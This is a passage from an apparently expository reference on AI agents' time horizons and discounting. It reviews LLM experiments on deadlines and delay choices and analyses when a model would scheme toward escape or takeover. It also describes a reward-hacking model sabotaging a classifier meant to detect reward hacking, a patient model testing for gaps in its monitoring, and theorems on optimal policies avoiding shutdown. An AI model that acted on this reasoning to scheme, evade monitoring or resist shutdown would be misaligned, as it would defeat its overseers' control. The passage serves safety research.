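|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained on linked attempts did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect of an agent that uses its first attempt to gather information. The comparison is slightly confounded because both models trained on the same total number of attempts, so the linked one had less practice at first attempts. But it does show that training can make a language agent use one "episode" to prepare for the next when the update credits it for doing so. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar method, also with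 one discount factor for steps within an episode and another for later episodes.

### Clocks for language models

Language models often have to infer how much time is left, as Pardo's agents without a clock did. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of model agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes of simulated time, with longer messages using more of it. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4% of deals when it was told the limit only at the start, and 32% when it was shown the remaining time at every turn. It closed 98–100% when the limit was a number of turns, so it could negotiate well enough under a limit it could count.

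Telling the model at every turn to act with urgency, without giving the time, worked even better than the countdown. The countdown's effect also varied between models. It raised GPT-4.1 from 44.7% to 72.0% but made almost no difference to a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode turned off. These experiments changed the models' inputs, not their training, so they show how well existing models use a clock.

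Training determines whether an agent takes the passage of time into account. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, used Q-learning to train simple agents to choose how long to deliberate before acting. Slower deliberation was more accurate. One agent trained with the clock stopped while it deliberated, and the other trained with the clock running. When both were tested with the clock running, the first chose the slowest option 94% of the time and missed 79% of its deadlines, while the second missed none.

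Developers can also design the reward so that the incentive changes gradually near a deadline. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains language models with a reward that rises more slowly as they approach the time limit, so that small timing differences don't cause large swings in its value.

Some commercial models are already time-aware in this sense, though their limit is measured in tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models receive updates on how many tokens they have left, and Anthropic trained them to use this information. Fortune (2025) reported that the software company Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 write notes and summaries for itself, especially near the limit. Such notes can help the model continue a task after the limit, whereas the hopping robot's dive would have ruined any attempt to continue.

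### What the behaviour leaves open about values

The time-aware robot's dive shows that an agent can learn to act as though nothing after a time limit mattered. But several kinds of agent would dive. One might want distance only before the limit. Another might want distance at any time, but have learned that the world stops at the limit. A third might have no goal, and have only learned to make a certain movement when the clock reading is low. Training never took the robot past the limit, so its behaviour doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

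This reference extends the Last Moment problem slightly to make the ambiguity exact. Suppose an agent gives weight e to each penalty after the boundary and expects N of them. Jumping on the last step is then worth 1 − eN. If the agent expects the game to continue for 1,000 more steps, any weight above 0.001 will stop it from jumping. But in training the game ends, so N is zero and the jump is worth 1 for any e. An agent that always jumps in training could therefore still care about later penalties as much as earlier ones.

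Changing what the agent believes about the end of the episode, as in the two offers described earlier, could reveal e. But an agent that consists of a table of action values has no separate beliefs to change. Krueger's REINFORCE agents were simpler still, with a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting. We can infer from their cooperation which behaviour the algorithms reinforced, but that is probably not enough to call it concern for the future.

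In more capable models too, removing an incentive doesn't determine the model's values. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, including a supervisor's judgement of how useful the step would be later. In their tests, this prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced. They caution that the method only removes the incentive for such cheating. A model that acquired a character from other training might still pursue plans that this training didn't reward.

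Language models can at least learn from their instructions that a game is about to end. Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, using games that included ten-round dilemmas with a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, much like an agent that has solved the Last Moment problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56–57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

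Continued cooperation in the last round doesn't imply concern for what happens after it. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for itself, but can't rule out that they don't reason backwards from the end of the game. The second explanation is plausible for weaker models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed more to a shared pot when the game had no fixed end, but in a game with an explicit final round it usually kept contributing the same amount. Smaller models behaved the same way with or without a fixed end.

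*Coopshift* (2026) comes closer to changing only the model's belief about the future. Its experiment gave models identical records of past play, then told them either that this was the final round or that another would follow with 99% probability. Across seven games, the prospect of more rounds could raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game and the model. Models told to expect another round were also told to maximize their long-run points, so a change in behaviour could reflect a new goal as well as a new belief.

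## Time preferences measured in language models

Games with a known last round show a model's attitude to the future only through its willingness to cooperate. Economists and psychologists measure people's attitudes more directly, by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and researchers have begun to offer language models the same choice. The models' answers depend heavily on how the researchers ask, and none of the questions is about what happens after the model's episode ends.

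### From choices to a curve

Suppose a person can have $40 today or $60 in 50 days. If she discounts hyperbolically, the later $60 is worth 60/(1 + 50k) dollars to her today, where k sets how steeply she discounts. This equals $40 when k is 0.01, so her k is above 0.01 if she takes the $40 and below it if she waits. A questionnaire repeats this choice with many amounts and delays, and the researcher picks the k consistent with the most answers.

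The Monetary Choice Questionnaire has 27 of these items. In a 1999 study, Kris Kirby and colleagues used it to estimate a k of about 0.013 per day for people who did not use drugs and 0.025 for heroin patients. At those rates, $100 received in a month is worth about $72 today to the first group and $57 to the second.

The scoring assumes a hyperbolic curve, so it can't detect a cutoff. Someone who cares equally about each of the next 60 days and not at all about later ones would wait 50 days to turn $40 into $41, which implies a k below 0.0005. She would refuse to wait 100 days to turn $40 into $80, which implies a k above 0.01. No k fits both answers, but the method still returns the best-fitting k and counts the misfit as inconsistency.

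### Patient on one test, impatient on another

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba and to versions of Gemini and Claude. The estimated discount rate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three models. The paper describes the models' discount rates as 3 to 8 times lower than those of the human controls. The ratio was between 5 and 8 when the Qwen models played an ordinary adult with a stable job, and fell to about 3 only when Qwen3-4B played a heroin user.

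A second method gave nearly the opposite result. For each item, the researchers kept the immediate reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward until the model changed its answer. The average k was 0.076 for Qwen3-4B and 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, about six times the human figure. A few extreme items raised these averages, but Qwen3-4B's median of 0.018 was still above the human figure. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 items.

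Asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering made its choices more erratic. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that immediate money is useful. When playing a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but not over $925, even though it argued for taking the money immediately in both cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models they tested have no stable preference of the kind the questionnaire is meant to measure. That seems right, and it means the headline figure of 3 to 8 describes only the models' answers to this questionnaire.

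### Choosing under a stated deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts named a time horizon and asked for the choice with the greatest benefit within it. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the six-month investment pays out in time, so they count choosing it as coherent.

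Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first, chose the ten-year investment 47% of the time with a one-year horizon, 50% with two years and 53% with five. These figures are close to 50% because the model almost always chose whichever option came first. Swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The original Qwen3-4B instead chose the ten-year investment more often as the horizon grew, reaching 92% at five years, although the money would still have come too late.

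Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several other leading models of the time were coherent in 95–100% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 never chose the ten-year investment at horizons up to five years and always chose it at ten. The paper attributes this pattern in the Claude models to a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", partly because the smaller ones chose according to the options' position at 20 and 50 years. But correct reasoning would also lead a model to switch at ten years, because the investment pays out then. Moving the payment to year three would help distinguish the two explanations.

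When no horizon was stated, most of the models the paper reports in detail preferred the larger, later sum. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94% of the time when that option was presented second and 17% when it was presented first, so the average of 55% is weak evidence about the model's patience.

The questionnaire results don't predict these choices. With a k of 0.0025, $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900 today and $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700, so Qwen3-4B should have taken the earlier payment, but it took the later one 97% of the time. This may be partly because the model, like people, discounts large sums less steeply than small ones, but a single discount curve would not describe its choices.

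### How the model represents a deadline

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents the time horizon internally even when it chooses badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) on 4,588 prompts with horizons from seconds to centuries, and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. At the end of the user's message, the activations lay in order from the shortest horizon to the longest, but those for prompts that would lead to opposite choices overlapped. A few tokens later, where the model's reply begins, the activations had separated into two groups according to the choice.

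The ordering appeared to follow a curve, and its direction flipped between earlier positions in the prompt. These observations come from two-dimensional plots of a 2,560-dimensional space, and the researchers did not test the shapes statistically.

In one pair of prompts, adding a sentence that gave an eight-month horizon changed the model's choice from $500,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. To test which parts of the network matter, researchers copied activations from the run with the sentence into the run without it, which also changed the choice. The copied activations had little effect at layer 20 of 36 and nearly the full effect by layer 24.

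A model can therefore turn a graded quantity into an abrupt choice. But the graded quantity here is a deadline given in the prompt. The experiment did not test whether there is a representation of how much the model itself cares about each date.

### Shifting the preference

The researchers also tried to make the model more or less patient by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. They computed the vector from the average difference between activations on long-term and short-term answers. At the best setting, steering multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 on 20 test prompts. Stronger steering made the model's text incoherent.

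Steering also affected open-ended advice. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses from −10 (extreme short-term focus) to +10 (extreme long-term focus). The largest average shifts were +2.7 and −5.7. Advice to a struggling team ranged from stressing resilience and shared purpose to setting urgent deadlines. The scores come from 13 prompts and nobody checked them against human ratings, so they are evidence of little more than a change in emphasis.

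An instruction can sometimes have the same effect. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the eight choices, and each model had to name the first one at which it would wait. Switching at 19 cents implies that three more weeks of delay reduce the value of a payment by about 5%.

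The researchers told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the discount factors that its answers implied. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models with built-in reasoning, came near the largest possible difference of 0.33. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think about the future. The two reasoning models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. Placing the imagined speaker in Iran, Europe or the United States made no consistent difference.

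This list has only one pair of dates, so it gives one point on a discount curve. Suppose a model's answer implies that a payment in week four has 70% of the weight of one in week one. If the model's curve is exponential, a payment in week 52 has about 0.2% of that weight. If the curve is hyperbolic, the figure is about 12%, and if the curve drops once and then stays level, the figure is still 70%. We can't tell from measurements over three weeks which of these curves the model has.

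When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek to explain its choice, the reply was that it had no preferences or use for money and had modelled how people usually decide. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but this one is consistent with the evidence that a role or an instruction can easily change the answer.

### Payments the model never receives

All these tests describe money that someone will receive in the future. The model gets none of it, and if its episode ends with its reply, even the "immediate" payment comes after the episode. A model with a hard cutoff at the end of its reply would be indifferent between the payments themselves. It would still have to answer, and would presumably give the answer its training had rewarded. A model that cared about all of time could give the same answer.

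The investment test doesn't show how much weight models give to what happens after an episode ends. The models are asked for the greatest benefit by a certain date, but an accountant can maximize this year's profits at a client's request and still care a great deal about next year. The high coherence of the frontier models is therefore evidence that they can use a deadline, which matters for whether they could pursue a goal with one.

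### When behaviour hides the discount function

Testing a model with rewards that matter to it would remove one problem, but another would remain, because a choice depends on the weight the model gives a date multiplied by the value it gives the outcome. Suppose the coin agent chooses one coin before the bell over five coins after it. It may give later coins little weight, or it may want only coins that the developers count and expect nobody to count the later ones.

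*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, even when an observer knows the agent's discount function and can watch it indefinitely. In nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, some of those reward functions would produce different behaviour under another discount function, if the two discount functions treat the first step of delay differently.

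A rolling cutoff and a goal with no time limit both give the next step full weight, so they don't meet that condition. Skalse and Abate prove a weaker result for such cases, which guarantees the ambiguity in at least one environment if the two functions differ at some delay an episode could contain. Neither theorem proves that the discount function is impossible to identify. But if two functions differ only at delays longer than any episode, no choice within an episode can depend on the difference, so watching the agent in training can't reveal it.

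Small mistakes about discounting can also cause large mistakes about reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, assuming a slightly wrong discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. The cause is potential shaping, a kind of bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 receives 990 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 on the next step for leaving it. The loss counts as 990 at the time of entry, so it cancels the bonus. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.98 counts the loss as 980 and thinks the agent gains 10 points by visiting the room. Larger bonuses with matching losses can make this error arbitrarily large.

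*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a standard model of a partly random agent tolerates any error in the observer's assumption about how random the agent's choices are. It also notes that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so an observer could realistically assume the wrong discount factor.

Behaviour is better evidence of an agent's time preferences when the experimenter offers the same kind of outcome at several dates, ensures that the agent values it equally apart from the date, and knows what the agent expects to happen. The money questionnaires meet the first requirement, but they mostly don't establish whether the model values the money equally apart from the date or what it expects to happen.

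### A classifier outside the episode

The analysis of reward-seeking models discussed earlier cites an example that does involve an outcome beyond the episode. Researchers asked a model trained to exhibit reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly and wrote a faulty prompt. Nobody would apply the classifier to the model's current episode, so sabotaging it could not protect the model's reward for that episode.

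Anthropic has built a model of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, its researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and then also engaged in deception and sabotage in other situations.

The analysis treats the transcript as weak evidence that the model cared about future reward. I wouldn't call it stronger evidence, because the researchers set out to produce a model that cheats, and ordinary training may not produce the same motives. The model might also have acquired a general habit of sabotage, or mistakenly expected the classifier to judge its current work. Even if it wanted to protect later cheating, we can't tell from one act of sabotage whether it cared about only the next episode or every future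 episode.

### A proposed experiment at the boundary

A more decisive test would measure how much an agent will give up for outcomes on both sides of a boundary it knows about. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment.

An experimenter could train the coin agent with a visible clock and a bell at minute ten. During training, the agent would see that the yard continues after the bell and learn from deliveries before the bell that promised coins arrive, but it would never be offered a trade across the bell. The experimenter would then stop updating the agent and, at minute nine, offer it a choice between one coin now and X coins at a later time, raising X until it accepts the later coins. If the agent is otherwise indifferent between early and late coins, its weight on the later time is 1/X of its weight on minute nine.

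The possible shapes predict different prices:

| Learned concern | Price at minute 9.9 | Price at minute 10.1 | Price at minute 11 | Price at minute 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff at the bell | 1 | None high enough | None high enough | None high enough |
| Ramp from the bell to minute 11 | 1 | 1.1 | None high enough | None high enough |
| Halving every five minutes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | About 1,200 |
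| Drop to a floor of 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No time limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There is a jump between the first two columns and a long tail in the last. The experiment cannot confirm that a weight is exactly zero. If the agent refuses 10,000 coins, its weight is below one in 10,000, but it might still accept a larger offer.

Doubt about delivery would distort the prices. An agent that gives later coins full weight but expects to receive them only 1% of the time will also ask for 100. To check for this, the experimenter could train a second group of agents with the bell at minute 20 and make them the same offers. For them, minute 11 falls inside the episode, so a high price there would point to distrust or ordinary impatience. If the jump moves to minute 20 with the bell, training on the boundary probably caused it. Running the test at a different simulation speed would show whether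 the agent's limit depends on clock time or the number of steps.

With a language model, the experimenter would also have to vary the order and wording of the offers, because order alone often determined the choice in the investment test. The model should have to give up something that affects its score, such as effort on its current task, and not just say what it would choose. A pretrained model may already have attitudes to time learned from text, so the experimenter would need to make the same offers before and after the experimental training and compare the choices.

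Carlsmith has proposed studying the temporal horizons of models' goals experimentally. His idea of tempting a model to give up reward now for more after the episode uses the same kind of offer. But training a model to refuse those offers changes the weight the experiment is meant to measure, so the measurement has to come before that training. It should also come before the model understands its situation well enough to hide its goals.

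No one appears to have published a test of this kind. The cooperation experiments by Krueger and colleagues came closest, but they used only one delay and trained the agents throughout.

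## How much a small post-episode weight matters

Suppose an experiment found that the coin agent gives coins at the bell 1/32 as much weight as coins at the start of the episode. Whether this matters depends on what the agent could gain later, how likely it is to succeed and how long it would have to wait. The calculations below are original to this reference unless a source is cited.

### The price of a later payoff

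Say the agent can give up an amount c of in-episode reward for a chance p of a payoff of size G at time t. If reward now has a weight of 1, the agent accepts when

w(t) · p · G > c

With a post-episode weight of 1/32 and a 10% chance of success, a payoff has to be more than 320 times what the agent gives up during the episode to be worth pursuing. With a hard cutoff, the weight w(t) is zero after the episode ends, so no later payoff is large enough.

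If c is zero, any positive weight decides the choice. For example, the agent might be able to cross the yard by two paths with equal numbers of coins, one of which passes over a switch that starts a machine after the bell. An agent with a weight of one in a billion will take that path. It loses no reward by doing so, so training doesn't discourage it. (An agent that chooses partly at random would barely favour the path.)

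A model that schemes during training may be close to this situation, because performing well both earns reward now and protects its later plans. Carlsmith compares it to a worker who enjoys making widgets, likes good performance reviews, and also hopes to earn money for charity. The charitable motive doesn't have to be strong, because all three motives are reasons to do the same work. Carlsmith is less sure what happens when the motives conflict, as when an escape attempt would ruin the current task. In that case c is positive, and a tiny weight may not be enough.

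### Tails that start at the same height

The four tails in this table all equal 1/32 at the end of a ten-minute episode. Times are measured from the start of the episode, and the small numbers are approximate.

| Tail | Minute 10 | One hour | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every two minutes | 1/32 | 10^−9 | 10^−217 | 10^−79,111 |
| Hyperbolic, with k = 3.1 per minute | 1/32 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.0000006 |
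| Ramp that reaches zero at minute 11 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant floor | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

These agents demand very different numbers of coins a day later in exchange for one coin now. The agent with the floor wants more than 32, the hyperbolic agent wants about 4,500, and the exponential agent wants about 10^217, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The agent with the ramp refuses any offer. An experimenter who measured concern only at the end of the episode would think all of them equally likely to make trouble.

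The hyperbolic agent's price rises to about 1.6 million for coins a year away. Nobody in the yard could pay that, but it might be a modest sum for a system that controlled a large company.

The height of the tail at the bell matters much less than its shape. If the exponential tail started at full weight instead of 1/32, it would fall to 1/32 within ten minutes. Dividing the whole hyperbolic tail by 32 would raise the agent's price for coins a year away to about 52 million, still far below the exponential agent's price.

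Exponential decay is less reassuring when it is slow. An agent whose concern halves every 36.5 days gives an outcome a year away about a thousandth of full weight. During a ten-minute episode, its concern falls by only 0.013%, so in practice nobody could distinguish it from an agent with no time limit. A two-minute half-life is safe over a year because it is fast enough to be obvious within the episode.

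### Payoffs that grow while the agent waits

The table holds the payoff fixed, but many payoffs grow. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a rule for growing payoffs and applies it to animals, investors and learning algorithms. An agent should wait while the payoff's growth rate is higher than the agent's discount rate, and collect when the growth rate falls to that level.

If coins accumulate at a steady rate, an agent whose concern halves every two minutes should collect them after about 2.9 minutes. But if the number of coins doubles every minute, it grows faster than the agent's concern decays, so the value to the agent of collecting them later doubles with every two minutes of delay. Tannira and Bettencourt find that the agent should then wait forever. Real growth eventually reaches limits, but an agent could have reason to wait until it does.

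Hyperbolic concern makes this easier, because its discount rate falls with delay. After the first few minutes, the rate is about 1/t, or roughly 100% per year at one year and 5% at twenty. If the hyperbolic agent can invest a coin at 5% per year, the investment loses value to the agent for the first twenty years, because the agent's discount rate is above 5%, and gains value after that. After about 400 years, it is worth as much to the agent as a coin at the start of the episode.

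This assumes that the agent keeps its original curve and that the investment survives. A 5% yearly risk of losing everything would cancel the growth. Volatility also matters to an agent that dislikes risk. In a standard model of random growth, Tannira and Bettencourt show that the effective growth rate is

g − ησ²/2

where g is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility and η is the agent's aversion to risk. If g is 10%, σ is 30% and η is 2, the effective rate is only 1%. With a discount rate of 2%, this agent should take the money now, while one that is indifferent to risk should wait.

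Information can be worth waiting for too. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an agent that can take a safe option every time or try an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar option pays 1 per step if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and one try reveals which. If the chance that it is good is ψ, the agent should try it when the safe option pays less than

ψ / (1 − γ + γψ)

An agent can take a safe option with a known reward, or try one that has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 1 on every step and otherwise gives nothing. One try reveals which, and the agent can then return to the safe option. If it cares only about the current step, it should try the uncertain option when the safe one gives less than 0.1 per step. This threshold rises to 0.53 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 0.92 at 0.99. A model deciding whether to look for a gap in its monitoring faces a similar choice, at least if a failed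 search loses it only the effort spent, so a patient model would have reason to test quite unlikely possibilities.

Growth also makes discounting harder to measure. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an agent that expects payoffs to grow slowly looks just like one that discounts quickly, so a tester who ignored growth expectations could mistake the first for the second. Even if we correctly measured how fast the coin agent discounts, we still wouldn't know how long it would wait somewhere with faster growth.

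### A small part that decays slowly

A fast average decay can also hide a small part that decays slowly. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for public projects whose effects last for centuries, when nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He argued that planners should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

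For instance, suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives a dollar in 100 years a weight of 0.018. But its weight is 0.37 at 1% and 0.0009 at 7%, so its average weight is 0.18, which is ten times as much and comes almost entirely from the 1% case.

If the possible rates r_j are constant and have probabilities p_j, the average weight at time t is

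A(t) = Σ p_j · e^(−r_j·t)

The discount rate that this curve implies at each moment is an average of the r_j, weighted by p_j · e^(−r_j·t). As t grows, the weights on the higher rates shrink relative to the weight on the lowest. Weitzman proved that the implied rate therefore approaches the lowest possible rate, however improbable that rate is.

Suppose 99.9% of the coin agent's concern halves every two minutes and the other 0.1% halves every year. After a year, the fast part has shrunk to about 10^−79,111 of the original total and the slow part to 0.0005, so the agent would give up one coin now for more than 2,000 coins in a year. Averaging the decay rates instead would give a half-life of about 2.002 minutes, which would suggest that no possible offer could persuade it to wait.

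At the bell, this agent's weight is 0.0322, compared with 0.0313 without the slow part. An experimenter would have to measure the weight to within about 3% to notice the difference. By minute 20 the slow part makes up half of the remaining weight, and by the end of the first hour it makes up nearly all of it. A test of post-episode concern should therefore include long delays, even if concern seems to collapse at the boundary.

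The source of the mixture also matters. An agent could have this curve because it adds up several drives, such as a strong urge to pick up nearby coins and a faint preference for a rich yard next year. Such an agent would accept the 2,000 coins.

If instead one training run in a thousand produced an agent with a one-year half-life and the rest produced agents with a two-minute half-life, the average curve would be the same. But 999 of the agents would refuse any possible offer, and the other would trade one coin now for slightly more than two in a year. The average would describe none of the agents, so developers would need to examine each one.

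Hyperbolic tails are long for the same reason. Fedus and colleagues use a result from Sozou that a hyperbola with parameter k is an average of exponential curves whose rates have a mean of k. The hyperbola in the table has a mean rate of 3.1 per minute, which corresponds to a half-life of about 13 seconds. That is much shorter than the exponential agent's two minutes, but the average includes curves with rates close to zero, and these decay slowly enough to make the tail long.

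*Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves that a mixture of hyperbolas discounts the distant future using the harmonic mean of the possible values of k, which is lower than the ordinary average but higher than the minimum. If k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, the harmonic mean is about 0.2. As the delay grows, the more patient curve's share of the weight (k = 0.1) levels off at about 99%.

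### Waiting for a chance to escape

A model has a reason to scheme only if its goal extends to the time when scheming would produce results. Carlsmith imagines a model trained on ten-minute episodes whose goal is to get gold coins over the next six months, but which can't escape or take over for at least a year. It has a beyond-episode goal but no incentive to scheme for an escape, because the six months would end before it could escape.

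If a model's concern stops at six months, it has no reason to scheme for an outcome a year away. If its concern instead halves every six months, that outcome still has a quarter of its full weight, and the model might well scheme for it. So it is risky to summarize a model's patience as "about six months" without saying what happens to its concern after that.

Carlsmith also notes that an opportunity to escape might come much sooner if AI progress is very fast when the model is in training. If it came after four months, even a model whose concern stops at six months would have two months to gather coins, without any change in its goal. A limit that looked safe when developers expected slow progress could therefore fail.

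Scheming requires only enough patience for a model to care about what it could do after escaping. Discussions of scheming often assume much more, that a model would care equally about all times and would give up a lot for distant galaxies that take millions of years to reach. Carlsmith considers the arguments for this fairly weak. Developers may want models that plan a year ahead, but maximizing profit in a year is quite different from maximizing profit over all time.

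A low chance of success or a small gain can also reduce the incentive. Escape may be possible only for a model two generations later. The present model could keep its goal through its own training and still gain nothing, because developers will train its successors separately. Unless those successors are likely to end up with similar goals anyway, the present model would have to influence their training while people monitor it. If it had a 10% chance of passing on its goal at each of the two steps, its overall chance would be 1%, not counting the risk that the escape itself fails.

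In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model at a second-tier company expects many AI systems with different goals to rebel in a few years. It could join them, but it might get only a small share of the resulting power, or none.

Some models may need much less patience because they only want their goals to survive into later training episodes. A curious model, for instance, might perform well now because it expects better chances to satisfy its curiosity next week. Concern that extends only a few days past the episode could be enough. Carlsmith finds such models less frightening, since they wouldn't be working toward an escape and might reveal their motives once those chances came.

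### A dozen paperclips or 10^70

How much the agent wants also matters. In another example from Carlsmith, a model values every additional paperclip equally. It can make perhaps a dozen paperclips during training before its developers notice and modify it, or wait for an unlikely takeover that would let it make 10^70. It waits, because even a tiny chance of making that many is worth more to it than a dozen.

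The same arithmetic limits how much exponential decay helps. Going from a dozen paperclips to 10^70 takes about 229 doublings, so 229 halvings of concern would cancel the difference. If the takeover is a year away and certain to succeed, the model prefers to wait if its concern has a half-life of more than about 1.6 days. Cutting the chance of success to 1% raises the required half-life by only about an hour. With a two-minute half-life, the model would turn down the 10^70 paperclips if they were more than about eight hours away. So with a goal like this, decay protects us only if it is very fast compared with the wait.

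Suppose the model wants to make at least one paperclip. Making a dozen now would almost guarantee success, so that option is worth, say, 0.999 out of a possible 1. A takeover plan with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5, even if the model gives later outcomes full weight. Extra galaxies could provide backup paperclips and computers to check them, but as Carlsmith says, these benefits hardly seem worth giving up the dozen.

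A model with a modest goal can still have reason to wait until after the episode if it can't achieve that goal during it. If training never lets the model make a paperclip, the model has, as Carlsmith puts it, "nothing else going on." It loses nothing by waiting, so even a small chance of making one later may be enough to motivate it.

He also criticizes the common inference that because most goals would benefit from power, most agents will try to get it. Many people would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company, because that takes a lot of effort and usually fails. The inference applies better to a superintelligence that can gain power with almost no effort than to a model that its developers still control. I find this convincing for models with modest goals, but it doesn't reassure me much about a model that values every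 additional paperclip equally.

### Goals with diminishing returns

Between these two goals are ones that always benefit from more resources, but by less and less. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, recommends training models to value money and other resources in this way. Its main example is a model that assigns w dollars the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Utility rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, however rich the model becomes. A risk-neutral model with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of it. The risk-averse model would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought it had only a 51% chance of getting paid. Cooperating and attempting a takeover each give it a roughly even chance of near-maximum utility, and payment is slightly more likely than a successful takeover.

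Diminishing returns also limit the effect of a small post-episode weight. Suppose a model gives the time after a takeover a weight of 1/32 and has a 50% chance of succeeding. The takeover is then worth at most 1/64, or about 0.016, to the model. A guaranteed payment of about $1.60 during the episode is worth slightly more. For a risk-neutral model with the same weight, the payment would have to be 1/64 of the universe.

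Discounting can make such deals cheaper or more expensive, depending on whether the payment or the gains from rebellion come later. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying for some safety research later, once people can judge its quality. If the model discounts by 10% per year, the $394 rises to about $633 for a payment in five years. If its concern halves every year, the $394 rises to about $12,600. Both figures assume that the model would gain from rebelling immediately. If those gains took a year to arrive and the payment came at once, the model whose concern halves every year would accept about $67.

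The proposal works only if the model thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. A very powerful model might be so sure of winning that no promise of payment would persuade it. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that developers might be able to make deals with weaker models first, or with the same model earlier in training, and use their help to align the powerful ones.

Too much risk aversion also causes problems. The model in the example would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, but a much more cautious model would steal the $10. Developers have a wide range to aim for between too little risk aversion and too much, since a model with a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01 would still cooperate for about $3.94 million.

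Nobody yet knows how reliably training can produce this kind of caution. But it would help with any of the tails in the table, because it limits the value of a takeover no matter when the takeover happens.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

So far, each example has started with a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked which actions are best for an agent under most goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the best possible policy. To define "most", they take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards. They say an action "tends to be optimal" if it is best under at least as many shuffles as the alternative.

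An agent at a junction can enter a room on the left or one on the right. The right-hand room has a copy of everything on the left, plus one more place where the agent can stay. Whenever a set of rewards makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right better, so right is the better choice at least as often. Turner and colleagues prove this for every discount factor from 0 to 1, but their proof requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, which is rare in complicated environments.

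The broader result is for a discount factor of 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. Under most shuffles, the best policy doesn't end up in any particular state forever. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so the best policy usually avoids it. With a discount factor of 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so a room with more options has no advantage if all rewards come from the same distribution.

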